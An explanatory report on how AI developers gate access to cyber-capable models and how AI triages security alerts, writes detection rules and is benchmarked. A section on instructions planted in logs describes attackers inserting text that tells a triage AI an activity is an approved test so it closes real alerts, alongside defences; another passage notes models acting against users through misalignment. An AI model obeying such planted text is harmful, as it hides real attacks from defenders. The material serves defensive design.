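OpenAI first controlled access through identity checks instead of a short list of partners. In February 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, it started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Researchers who needed a more permissive model than the pilot offered could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. The programme is now called Daybreak, and in August OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

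Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work, such as malware analysis, vulnerability triage and checking patches. OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most security teams. Individuals can also apply if they are at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key. But Blue members get the standard safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue members.

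Daybreak Red also reduces refusals on the Astra models and adds GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its members can build exploits and carry out penetration tests and red-team exercises, but only with the system owner's permission. When OpenAI launched the tiers in August, it said approved individuals could get both. It has since limited applications for Red to organisations, though a few individuals may have access as exceptions.

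Organisations in Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, and can reach it through OpenAI's API only from internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capabilities as Critical, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% in a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and that OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, says the model was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This matters because an agent that is good at breaking into systems could do a lot of damage on the wrong network.

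Daybreak's extra permissions are off until a member turns them on. A company can limit them to particular employees or projects, so the rest of its staff keep the ordinary safeguards. Members may not resell access or build it into a product for customers.

OpenAI tells applicants less than Anthropic does about how it decides. It weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen security more broadly. On its help page, OpenAI lists no required certificates, user limits or review times, and says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. With criteria this flexible, a talented researcher can get access without certificates, but a rejected applicant will find it hard to know what to fix.

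In April 2025, before either programme existed, Google offered its experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, free to selected organisations, professionals and non-profits for research.

### Getting the result without the model

Most organisations will never apply to any of these programmes. Developers hope to reach them through indirect access, in which a customer receives the model's output, such as a patch or an alert, but can't prompt the model.

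Anthropic's Claude Security lets a company use Claude Mythos 5 to scan its own code without giving it wider access to the model. Staff choose a collection of code, and Mythos scans it in the background. They get back a list of vulnerabilities, each with its type, a severity rating, a measure of confidence and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Staff who want to work on a patch interactively use whichever models their company already had.

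Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why the company considers it safer to offer the model through a restricted tool than to let users talk to it directly. Direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can keep rewording a request until it works, while a customer who can only press "scan" can't write prompts. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into products that hospitals, utilities and banks already use.

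OpenAI relies on partners for the same purpose, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. Some put the model inside a security product that gives customers limited, preselected outputs. Others sell a service, which OpenAI describes to prospective partners as one where the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome. In both cases, access to the model stays with the partner, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Partners may agree on the limits of each job with the customer and review the findings before anyone acts on them.

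Indirect access probably reduces misuse, but the outputs are still dual use. A list of unpatched vulnerabilities would be valuable to a thief, so a scanning service has to make sure that its customers own the code they submit. Indirect access also suits repeated, well-defined jobs better than investigations. Someone dealing with a break-in may need to ask a dozen unexpected questions, and a product that returns only patches can't answer them.

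### Three applicants

An independent researcher who reports browser vulnerabilities for bounties can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with an ordinary paid plan and a passport. She should have an answer in about two days. Bounty work counts as internal use, so it needs no further approval. If she is approved, Claude can help her check whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get.

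She can apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue once she has bought a hardware key. Blue gives her fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra, and doesn't include access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI places even proof-of-concept exploits, which only demonstrate that an attack is possible, in Red. Both companies therefore help her find a flaw but not produce the proof that would best convince a maintainer.

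She might do better by forming a company. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit (public acknowledgement for finding a catalogued vulnerability) as sufficient evidence from a testing firm if the credit is in the firm's name, and a one-person firm could have one. The firm would also need an Enterprise or API plan, background checks and controls on outgoing connections, and Anthropic might still refuse.

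A small hospital with three security staff needs no special access for much of its security work. Anthropic says its public models can sort alerts, review code and patch known problems, though filters set with a safety margin will sometimes block this work. If the team finds malware on a ward computer and Claude refuses to examine it, the hospital can apply for Defense Access. It must prove that it is a real organisation and confirm that it meets the security requirements. On one of Anthropic's Team plans, the looser filters would apply to every user in the hospital's account, whereas an Enterprise plan can limit them to the security staff.

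The hospital can't use Claude to attack its own network under Defense Access. It has no red team, so it would struggle to produce the evidence for the next tier. Anthropic tells organisations that use outside testers to have the testing firm apply. Running critical infrastructure doesn't qualify the hospital for Specialized Access either. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be an organisational application for Daybreak Blue. For a team this small, a product from its existing security supplier that uses Mythos or an OpenAI model may be more useful than either, since nobody has to learn to supervise an agent.

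Suppose the hospital hires a penetration-testing firm with five employees and no accreditation. The firm can seek Red Team Access by showing that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, has at least two testers with recognised certificates, and has done recent work for a client. It also needs all the security controls for that tier. The target for a decision is two weeks, but there are delays. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits.

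Even then, the firm can't use Claude on the hospital's network yet, because Anthropic's tiers cover only internal work by default. Serving clients requires a separate approval, which takes about another week. If the firm starts before it has that approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. The firm's staff must operate the model, review the results and give the hospital only a finished report. The right tier for the job is also slightly unclear. The rules list testing critical infrastructure under Specialized Access, but their examples are power grids and flight systems, so a hospital's office network probably falls under Red Team Access, though a careful firm would ask first.

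OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to the same job. Daybreak Red covers authorised penetration testing, and members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. But OpenAI also says Daybreak is for internal use and sends companies with externally facing work to its partner programme. The firm could reasonably read this as allowing its own staff to test a client's network, so long as the client never uses the model, but it could also read it as requiring a partnership. If OpenAI approves the firm for Red, the firm gets GPT-5.6-Cyber, but it would need another approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

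The hospital has the easiest application but probably the least time to use the models. The testing firm could get the most from them but has to do the most paperwork. The bug hunter can join quickly but hits a fixed limit, no matter how good her record is.

### Narrow or broad access?

The first argument for narrow access is that a capability is hard to take back. Each new account is one more that a criminal could steal or obtain by lying, and an exploit remains useful after the developer has closed the account. The models themselves also pose a risk. OpenAI warns that a model with reduced safeguards can cause harm through misalignment, meaning that it acts against its users' intentions, as well as through misuse. It advises Daybreak members to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to review what their agents do. A large software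 vendor can do this, but many of the organisations that most need help can't, which is a reason to give them patches and alerts before giving them an exploit-writing agent.

Small defenders lose out when access is restricted. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting a model that can write working exploits is practical, and welcomes the head start it gives to companies such as Mozilla and Cisco. But he argues that access favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, which are beyond the budgets of the open-source projects those companies depend on. He says this leaves independent maintainers "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools", and that checking customers' identities does nothing to make the maintainers' software stronger.

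His point about cost is fair for GPT-6 Cyber and Red Team Access, but less so for the lower tiers. A volunteer maintainer can join Anthropic's Defense tier on their own with the cheapest paid plan, although Mythos costs extra on that plan. An easier option for maintainers is OSS Scanner, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October. It gives open-source projects regular free scans by Anthropic's strongest models if they opt in, though maintainers still have to find time to check the results. In the same month, Anthropic launched a programme that sends engineers to organisations defending critical infrastructure, starting with the industrial equipment behind power, water and transport.

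OpenAI's response is mostly about scale. It says Daybreak includes thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and credits. It has since promised $1 billion in support for defenders such as water utilities and community banks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* calls the programme's existing reach modest compared with that ambition. Daybreak has ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June, but this overstates OpenAI's lead because many Daybreak members may have only Blue, while Glasswing members had Anthropic's strongest model.

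OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree less than their announcements suggest. In April, OpenAI criticised limiting access to small groups of approved partners, but in November it released GPT-6 Cyber to "a small number of approved customers", according to Shao's report. By then Anthropic, which had started with such a group, was admitting individuals to a programme that included Mythos. Both companies now offer broad access for defensive work and narrow access for exploit-writing, and both have kept individuals out of the tiers where most exploit development happens.

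That last restriction is the hardest to defend. Many independent researchers have a public record of responsibly reporting vulnerabilities, which is better evidence of good conduct than a certificate a company paid for. Anthropic already accepts a recent CVE credit from a firm, and it could accept several years of credits from an individual, along with a hardware key, a usage limit and closer monitoring. Some extra controls would be reasonable because a lone researcher is easier to rob or threaten than a company with managed devices.

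Developers should loosen access limits as other models improve. Anthropic applies this rule in Fable 5's filters. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and sees a benefit in letting it find and fix the ones those models can. Access programmes could follow the same rule. Once anyone can download an open-weight model that writes a certain kind of exploit, stopping a bug hunter from writing one with Claude or GPT-6 Cyber gives very little protection.

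## How can developers help build AI that detects attacks and sorts alerts?

A SOC rarely needs special access to a model for alert triage. At OpenAI, AI triages almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, according to *The Defender's Window* by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Building a system around the model to close alerts safely is harder, because nobody may ever look at a closed alert again. Developers can supply some of what such a system needs, but much of it has to come from the defender.

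### From alert to verdict

When an employee's account triggers an alert by logging in from an unfamiliar internet address, Elastic first runs a fixed search for a successful, low-risk login from the same address in the past 24 hours. If the search finds one, the system closes the alert without calling an AI model. Elastic's engineers prefer ordinary searches for predictable questions because they are faster and cheaper than an agent.

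If the alert isn't filtered out, the system gathers context. When Elastic's agents saw only the alert and related logs, their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60% of the time, and the analysts stopped reading the AI's summaries. The team then added each detection rule's investigation guide, personnel data showing whether the employee had just joined or was about to leave, and analysts' notes on the past 30 days of cases under the same rule. Elastic reports that agreement rose to 92% with the same model. Some of that rise may be because analysts now see the AI's verdict first and can accept it with one click.

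Anthropic's security team uses a system called CLUE, in which Claude searches chat messages, internal documents and code. If an administrator's account suddenly copies a database, Claude may find a message about planned maintenance that explains why. Anthropic (2026) reports that an investigation takes three to four minutes and about 25 calls to other software. The company is still working out how to measure what Claude misses.

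Developers can't supply this context, because it belongs to the defender, but they can supply connectors, the software that lets a model search a company's systems. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* offers a kit for building security agents that run in a closed-off environment, keep passwords away from the model and record what they do. Anthropic has also released an open-source tool that takes a raw clue, such as an internet address, and adds information from threat reports about who has used it and how.

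Defenders can also build much of this themselves. Grow Therapy's *Threat hunt AI* describes an AI analyst that the mental health company's security team runs for under $500 a month on infrastructure it already had. The team learned from what Anthropic and Slack had published about their internal systems. Developers may therefore help other defenders as much by explaining how their own SOCs work as by selling them an agent.

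Once the model has the context, it has to form explanations and check them. The unfamiliar login could be a thief with a stolen password, an employee on holiday or a phone reconnecting to its mail server. Each would leave different records. A thief might fail a few times before getting in and then open files the employee never uses, while a phone would log in to the same mailbox again and again.

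AI agents that investigate alerts often take an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong, when they may only have searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs that included an attack and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts. The agents used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in five common designs. One design closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking the model to review its own answer didn't fix this. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong.

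The researchers then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work between four roles:

- A strategist chooses what to search for and must commit to a proposed verdict.
- An executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records empty results separately from failed ones.
- An adversary sees the evidence but not the strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
- A judge decides, or orders another round of searching.

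AIDA needs concrete evidence of an attack to pass an alert to a person. To close an alert, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing it. In one case, the strategist saw seven logins to one mailbox within three minutes and proposed with 95% confidence that this was an attack. The adversary pointed out that all seven came from one internal address with no failed attempts, which would fit a mail program reconnecting. The judge correctly closed the alert.

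AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, while each of the five common designs missed at least 40%. But the argument between agents may matter less than the rules about evidence. On a smaller sample, the strategist alone did nearly as well as the full system, and the difference was within the margin of error.

A stronger model can help with this step, but larger models aren't always stronger. On the same smaller sample, a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did as well in AIDA as GPT-4.1, while a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion did much worse. A hospital that can't send its logs to another company might therefore run a small model on its own machines. Developers could help both customers who can share their logs and those who can't by training models on whole investigations, including ones where a search finds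 nothing and the model should try a different search.

### Verdict and confidence

A verdict is useful to an analyst only if it comes with evidence the analyst can check quickly. Elastic's investigating agent has to state why the rule fired, what a malicious case would look like and whether this one matches. It also lists every search it ran and suggests whom to ask for confirmation. CLUE sorts alerts into categories such as "false positive" and "expected behavior" and gives each a confidence score.

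Confidence scores help only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of verdicts with a score of 90% are right. The strategist's score of 95% for a reconnecting mail program shows that a single score can mislead, and AIDA's judge doesn't use the scores as cut-offs. Developers can work on calibration better than most defenders can. A SOC that sees a handful of real attacks a month would need years to tell whether a model is right 99% or 99.9% of the time. A developer can test on attacks from many sources and tell customers when a new model's scores mean something different from the old one's.

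The defender still has to check the scores against its own cases, since its network may differ from the developer's test data. For every case, Elastic's system records the AI's verdict, the AI's confidence and the analyst's reason for closing the case, which is the data needed for this check.

The last step is to close the alert or pass it to a person. Brockman suggests that a team start by having an agent review alerts that people have already resolved, rather than starting with an autonomous SOC. At this stage, the agent can read logs but not change anything. It can then move to live alerts, and later close some narrowly defined false positives on its own. Reviewing old alerts takes little effort and shows the team which kinds of alert the agent gets wrong before those mistakes matter.

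### Writing, testing and repairing detection rules

Triage can only sort the alerts that detection rules raise. Writing and maintaining those rules is called detection engineering, and bad rules can cause more work than slow triage. In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, one rule that matched successful email logins raised 433 alerts, more than a third of the total, and none of them was part of the attack.

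A model writing a detection rule starts from a report about an attack. It works out which techniques the attacker used, finds the logs that would show them, tries some searches and turns the best one into a rule. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on all of these stages. The agents write each rule twice, once in a query language that can run directly on the logs and once in Sigma, a common format that software can translate for different security products.

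One of the easy tasks concerns "at", a Linux program that runs a command at a later time. An attacker can use it to get back into a machine after the defenders think they have removed them. The rule has to match both the program's name and the way the attacker passes it a command. If the rule matches every use of "at", it will raise an alert whenever an administrator uses the program to schedule a backup, but if it matches only the exact command in the report, an attacker can evade it with a small change. In one of the hard tasks, set in a cloud service, an administrator creates a restricted group, which can stop other administrators from changing the accounts inside it, and then adds users to the group. Either event can be innocent, so the rule has to connect them.

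A model's first draft of a detection rule usually needs repair. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) describes AutoSigma, a system in which one model drafts a rule from a template and another checks its field names, logic and format. The first model then revises the draft, and the two repeat these steps until the rule passes. This catches obvious mistakes, but a rule can look correct and still fail to match the attack. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) found that several general models wrote well-formed rules with weak detection logic.

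It is safer to test the rule on logs that contain the attack, where it should raise an alert, and then on a few weeks of normal logs, where it should raise few. If the rule fails, the model can revise it using the entries that the rule missed or wrongly matched. Repair continues after the rule goes live. Elastic's investigating agent ends each report with a suggested improvement to the rule or a note that the rule worked as intended. Every exception added to a rule also gives attackers a way to avoid detection. If a team excludes its backup program from a rule, for example, an attacker can give their own tool the same name. The team should therefore retest the rule on the attack logs after each change.

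### Attack data and engineers

Most defenders have no logs of a real attack to test against, and they can't safely attack their live network to produce them. Developers and large technology companies can produce such logs. For CTI-REALM, Microsoft ran attacks based on 37 public reports and detection references in an isolated part of its own cloud, then removed personal information from the logs but kept the normal background activity.

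In 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to recreate attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. At that speed, a team can change a defence and repeat the attack the same day to see whether the change worked. The laboratory supplied the model plant and the expertise, which Anthropic lacked, and Anthropic supplied Claude. In one run, a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method. Variation like this makes the attack logs more useful, because a detection rule that recognises only one method would miss the other.

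Developers can also get attack data from misuse of their own models. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity, and maps their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. In the more detailed version, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) question whether attackers' technical sophistication or range of techniques is still a good guide to how dangerous they are. A SOC that ranks alerts by how skilled the intruder seems might therefore put some serious ones too low.

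This data is of limited use for writing detection rules. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, to build malware and other tools. The victim's logs don't record that work, only what the tools do once they arrive, so a developer would help more by running such tools in a laboratory and sharing the logs than by describing the attackers' prompts. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues work for Vectra, which sells detection products, but their point is sound.

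Writing rules doesn't always require a developer's strongest model either. Davaslioglu and Kompella trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples from 3,635 open-source rules, and it performed about as well as larger general models. It runs locally, which suits networks with no internet connection. Chakraborty and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model prepared notes, which closed a third of the gap between it and a larger model. Developers could publish such notes at almost no cost.

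Most SOCs will get their AI inside a product they already use. SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz are building Claude Opus 4.7 into their platforms. The security company Rapid7 uses GPT-5.5 for first triage and reports that its analysts spend 25% less time on false positives, though this is its own figure. Working through security vendors makes sense because they already have connections to their customers' logs and see attacks on many customers, while a developer would have to start from nothing with each customer.

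Engineers on site can learn things that aren't available through any connector, such as which colleague an analyst always calls before closing a certain kind of alert. They can also report the model's mistakes to the people who train it. Few examples are public. In June 2026, Small Wars Journal relayed a *Financial Times* report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the National Security Agency to put Mythos to use. The report relied on anonymous sources and concerned intelligence work, which may not have been defensive. No developer has enough engineers for every hospital, so those engineers will probably do more good at the vendors and consulting firms that serve many hospitals.

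### Why most flagged alerts are false

Triage systems have the same problem as safeguard classifiers, because real attacks are as rare among alerts as criminals are among users. Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real. Its AI catches 95% of the real ones, so it passes on 19 and closes the other. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,980 harmless alerts, or about 200. Analysts then get about 219 alerts, of which only about 9% are real.

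Now suppose that a better system wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless alerts but catches the same number of attacks. Suppose also, as in the table, that an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alert.

| | 2% wrongly flagged | 0.2% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts passed on | 19 | 19 |
| False alerts passed on | about 200 | about 20 |
| Share of passed-on alerts that are real | 9% | 49% |
| Real alerts closed by mistake | 1 | 1 |
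| Analysts' time per day | 73 hours | 13 hours |

The better system needs two analysts a day instead of nine. It may also catch more attacks, because analysts who find nothing in ten out of eleven alerts start to skim. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) links such overload to staff leaving and real incidents going unnoticed. A developer that advertises a 95% detection rate without giving the false alarm rate therefore leaves out information that a SOC needs.

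### When to close an alert unread

The AI in the first case closes 9,781 alerts a day, and one of them is real. Whether a person should read them anyway depends on what reading costs and what a miss costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *C* the cost of checking it and *L* the loss if a real attack goes unnoticed. Closing the alert unread costs *p* × *L* on average, and checking it costs *C*. Closing is therefore cheaper when

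*p* < *C* / *L*.

If a check costs $20 and a miss costs $200,000, the threshold is 20 / 200,000, or 1 in 10,000. The rate in the closed pile is 1 in 9,781, which is almost exactly break-even. Reading the whole pile would cost about $196,000 a day and save about $200,000, but it would take some 400 analysts, which no ordinary SOC has.

Calibrated confidence scores can help because they show which closed alerts are riskiest. Suppose half of the remaining risk lies in the tenth of closed alerts with the lowest confidence scores. Reading those 978 alerts would cost about $19,600 and save $100,000 on average. Each of the other alerts would have about a 1 in 17,600 chance of being real, which is low enough to close it unread.

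A second check by AI changes the threshold much more. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, so running it on all the closed alerts would cost under $1,100 a day. That would pay for itself if it caught more than about one in 190 of the missed attacks, not counting the analysts' time on any new false alarms. The second system would have to make different mistakes from the first, though, because the second check doesn't help if both systems close an alert after the same search comes back empty.

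The share of closed alerts that were harmless means little unless the reader knows how common attacks were among all the alerts. Of the alerts that AIDA closed, 99.3% were harmless. The other 0.7% were real attacks, a share about 70 times the threshold. But attacks caused 18% of the alerts in that test and only 0.2% in the invented SOC. If AIDA made mistakes at the same rates in the invented SOC, about 1 in 16,000 of its closed alerts would be real attacks, which is below the threshold.

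All of this assumes that a check always finds the truth, that every miss costs the same and that each real alert is a separate attack. Real attacks often trigger several alerts, so missing one may cost less. The federal agency that overlooked its Stowaway alert in 2024 caught the intruders through a different alert sixteen days later. The loss from a miss also varies between machines. If a miss on a hospital's patient monitoring system would cost $20 million, the threshold for that system's alerts is one in a million, and the AI should close far fewer of them. Developers can't set these thresholds for their customers, but they can let a SOC set a different one for each system.

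### Instructions planted in logs

An attacker can try to get an alert closed by planting text in the logs an AI reads, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. This doesn't require breaking in, because many logs record text that strangers supply, which may include emails, file names and the usernames typed in failed logins. The attacker could use this text to tell the AI that the activity is an approved test, or to give it new instructions.

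Current models have no reliable defence against prompt injection. A language model predicts the next piece of text from everything it is given, with no firm boundary between its operator's instructions and the data it is supposed to examine. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, doubts that anyone will ever fix language models as completely. He advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage the attacker can then do.

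The most important limit is on what the agent can do, and ordinary code should enforce it. If the agent can only read logs and recommend a verdict, an attacker who plants text in the logs can at worst get a real alert closed. If it can also disable accounts, an attacker might trick it into locking out the security team. An agent shouldn't be able to both search private messages and contact outside websites, because it could leak the messages.

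David C also recommends a rule, which Simon Willison helped formulate, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This is awkward for triage because the agent has to read strangers' text and search internal systems in the same investigation. Designers can split the job between two agents. One has no tools and reads the raw text, then fills in a fixed form with the time, address and type of event. The other searches the internal systems but sees only the form.

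Elastic's pipeline partly protects against planted text. The agent that looks for patterns in past cases has no tools, but its output includes free-text notes. Text that misled this agent could pass through the notes to the investigating agent, which does have tools. Elastic therefore overstates the protection when it says that the first agent's lack of tools ensures planted text can't override its behaviour.

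AIDA's requirement for positive evidence before closing an alert also helps, provided that the evidence comes from a source outsiders can't write to. If a log entry contains a claim that an activity is an approved test, the system should check the company's own calendar for the test. Filters that block known phrases are much weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction. Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

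Failed attempts to manipulate the AI with planted text are worth recording, because an attacker will probably need several tries. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) proposes reporting each attempt the safeguards catch as a security event on the analysts' dashboard. There is rarely an innocent reason for a log entry to address an AI, so one that does is good evidence of an attack. Developers can help by training models to prioritize their operators' instructions and by testing each new model against planted text before customers rely on it.

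Planted text also makes the closing threshold less reliable, because the threshold is set as if real alerts were closed only by chance. An attacker who has learned what the system closes can make his alerts look like that. Reading a random sample of closed alerts helps, since he can't know which ones a person will see. But at the invented SOC, a daily sample of 50 would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of catching a single hidden attack. Random checks work better against a trick that hides many alerts at once.

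## How are these detection and triage systems tested, and how well do they work?

Tests of security AI range from multiple-choice questions to months of work in a real security operations center (SOC). Artificial tests tend to measure accuracy, because researchers know exactly which events belong to an attack and can count what a system missed. Nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed in a working SOC, so studies there tend to measure whether analysts use the system.

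### Exam questions

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), built by Meta and CrowdStrike, is one of the best-known benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. It has 609 multiple-choice questions about malware and 588 about published reports on attackers. For the malware questions, the team ran malicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. In a simplified example, the record shows a file called "invoice_scanner.exe" starting other Windows programs, followed by connections to outside addresses. The model has to pick the Windows function that best indicates process injection, in which malware hides its code inside another program.

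A question can have several right answers, and a model gets credit only if it picks all of them and nothing else. The models got 23–34% of the malware questions right, and 43–53% of the questions about reports when they were given the reports as images. Random guessing would get less than 2% of either set right. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not have the large lead over other models that they have in mathematics and programming. All of the models tested are older than GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are a poor guide to the models defenders can use now.

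The format also leaves out much of an analyst's job, which includes deciding which records to look at and reaching a conclusion without a list of possible answers. Deason and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to compare models and warn against treating a score as a forecast of accuracy in a real SOC.

### Finding an attack in the logs

Microsoft's *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can investigate an attack by searching logs. The logs fill 57 tables and record eight staged attacks on a fictional company. In each question, the agent gets one alert and some related details, such as an account name, and must search the logs for a detail attached to a different alert in the same attack. For example, it might start from a suspicious email, find the account of the person who opened it, follow that account to a second machine and name the internet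 address that machine contacted.

A correct answer earns one point. An agent that reports only the last step before the answer gets 0.4, and each earlier step is worth 40% of the one after it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Because these averages include partial credit, Opus 4.5 fully answered at most 61% of the questions. The agents also had leads to work from, because Microsoft's security products had already raised the alerts that the questions connect.

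*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests whether models can find an attack without an alert or hint to start from. Agents get 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and have to mark the malicious events. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models, marking 3.8% of those events on average. This figure probably understates how useful the models are, because an analyst needs only a few such events to raise the alarm. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, announced that the same model had found 46% of the attack evidence per tactic (the type of goal an attacker pursues). Simbian gave no model a passing score on either measure. For now, these results are a good reason to keep detection rules and let models investigate what the rules flag.

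Writing detection rules is a separate skill, which the CTI-REALM benchmark measures. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the three best configurations, all Claude models, scored between 0.624 and 0.685 out of 1. Average scores were 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines and 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, where a rule has to connect several sources of data.

Test scores go out of date quickly. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tests reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does from its compiled code, on tasks designed to be absent from models' training data. In one group of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on the first attempt 44% to 64% of the time, depending on the conditions, while GPT-6 Astra did so 83% to 91% of the time. Scores also depend on how a task is worded. Adding one sentence about how the test grades malware clean-up raised Claude Opus 5.5's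 success rate from 76.3% to 82.1%, so a gap of a few points between two models may mean very little.

### Deciding which alerts to close

A triage test has to report both missed attacks and false alarms. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent missed only 14 of 475 real incidents but raised a false alarm on 85 of 319 harmless cases. At the invented SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, that rate would produce more than 2,600 false alarms daily. *SIR-Bench* compares the agent with a general estimate that human analysts typically catch 85–90% of real incidents, but no analysts judged the same cases.

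AIDA, the four-role system that missed 3.1% of attack alerts, had a relatively easy test. Of the 225 attack alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, 220 came from an attacker looking for hidden web pages or scanning WordPress sites for flaws. Only two came from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains an administrator's powers. AIDA is evidently good at recognising scans, but two alerts are too few to show how it would handle an intruder who is already inside.

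*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used a more varied set of 26 attack types in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. When Gemini 4 triaged every alert, false alarms fell from about 33 a day to three. But 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected were left with no open alert, so no analyst would have seen them.

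Canale then restricted which alerts Gemini 4 could close. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it was at least 90% confident. Over three simulated runs, the earlier stages detected 127 of 209 attacks. The rules sent 102 of those to analysts, and Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25. It also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

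A clean record on 25 attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system misses a share *m* of attacks, its chance of getting through *n* attacks without a miss is

(1 − *m*)^*n*.

A system that misses one attack in ten could still catch all 25 by luck, because the chance of doing so stays above 5% until the miss rate reaches about 11%. When Canale tried three new runs, Gemini 4 missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it.

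The simulated company also logs everything and can link most records to a person or machine, which few real organisations can do. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the testers' staged activity only once while staying within ten false alarms a day.

Each of these systems should have to outperform cheaper software. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a product that groups similar commands without using a language model. On hundreds of millions of alerts from customers, it removed 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones.

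| System | Test data | Real attacks lost in triage | False alerts still passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | Recorded logs, mostly scans | 3.1% of alerts | About 1% |
| Agent in *SIR-Bench* | Incident cases, 60% of them real | 2.9% of incidents | 27% |
| Gemini 4 alone (Canale) | Simulated company | 12 of 39 detected attacks | 10% |
| Gemini 4 with fixed rules (Canale) | Simulated company | 0 of 127 detected attacks, then 4 of 128 | 33% in the first three runs |
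| *Carbon Filter*, no language model | Customers' alerts | 0.1% of alerts or less | 18% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the attacks differ and missing an alert is less serious than missing a whole attack. For example, in Canale's first three runs with fixed rules, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks still had another alert open.

### Attacks on a model water plant

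In its work with Claude, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used more realistic equipment, the model water plant it runs for CISA. Researchers built software around Claude that turned plain-language instructions into chains of attack steps.

Anthropic describes the work as a proof of concept. It dates from the summer of 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 was a current model. The claim that three hours of work replaced several weeks is the laboratory's own estimate, not the result of a timed comparison with human experts. The published account covers only the attacks and gives no figures for how many a detection system noticed. For testing detection, the experiment is most useful as a quick source of new attacks.

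### Analysts with and without AI

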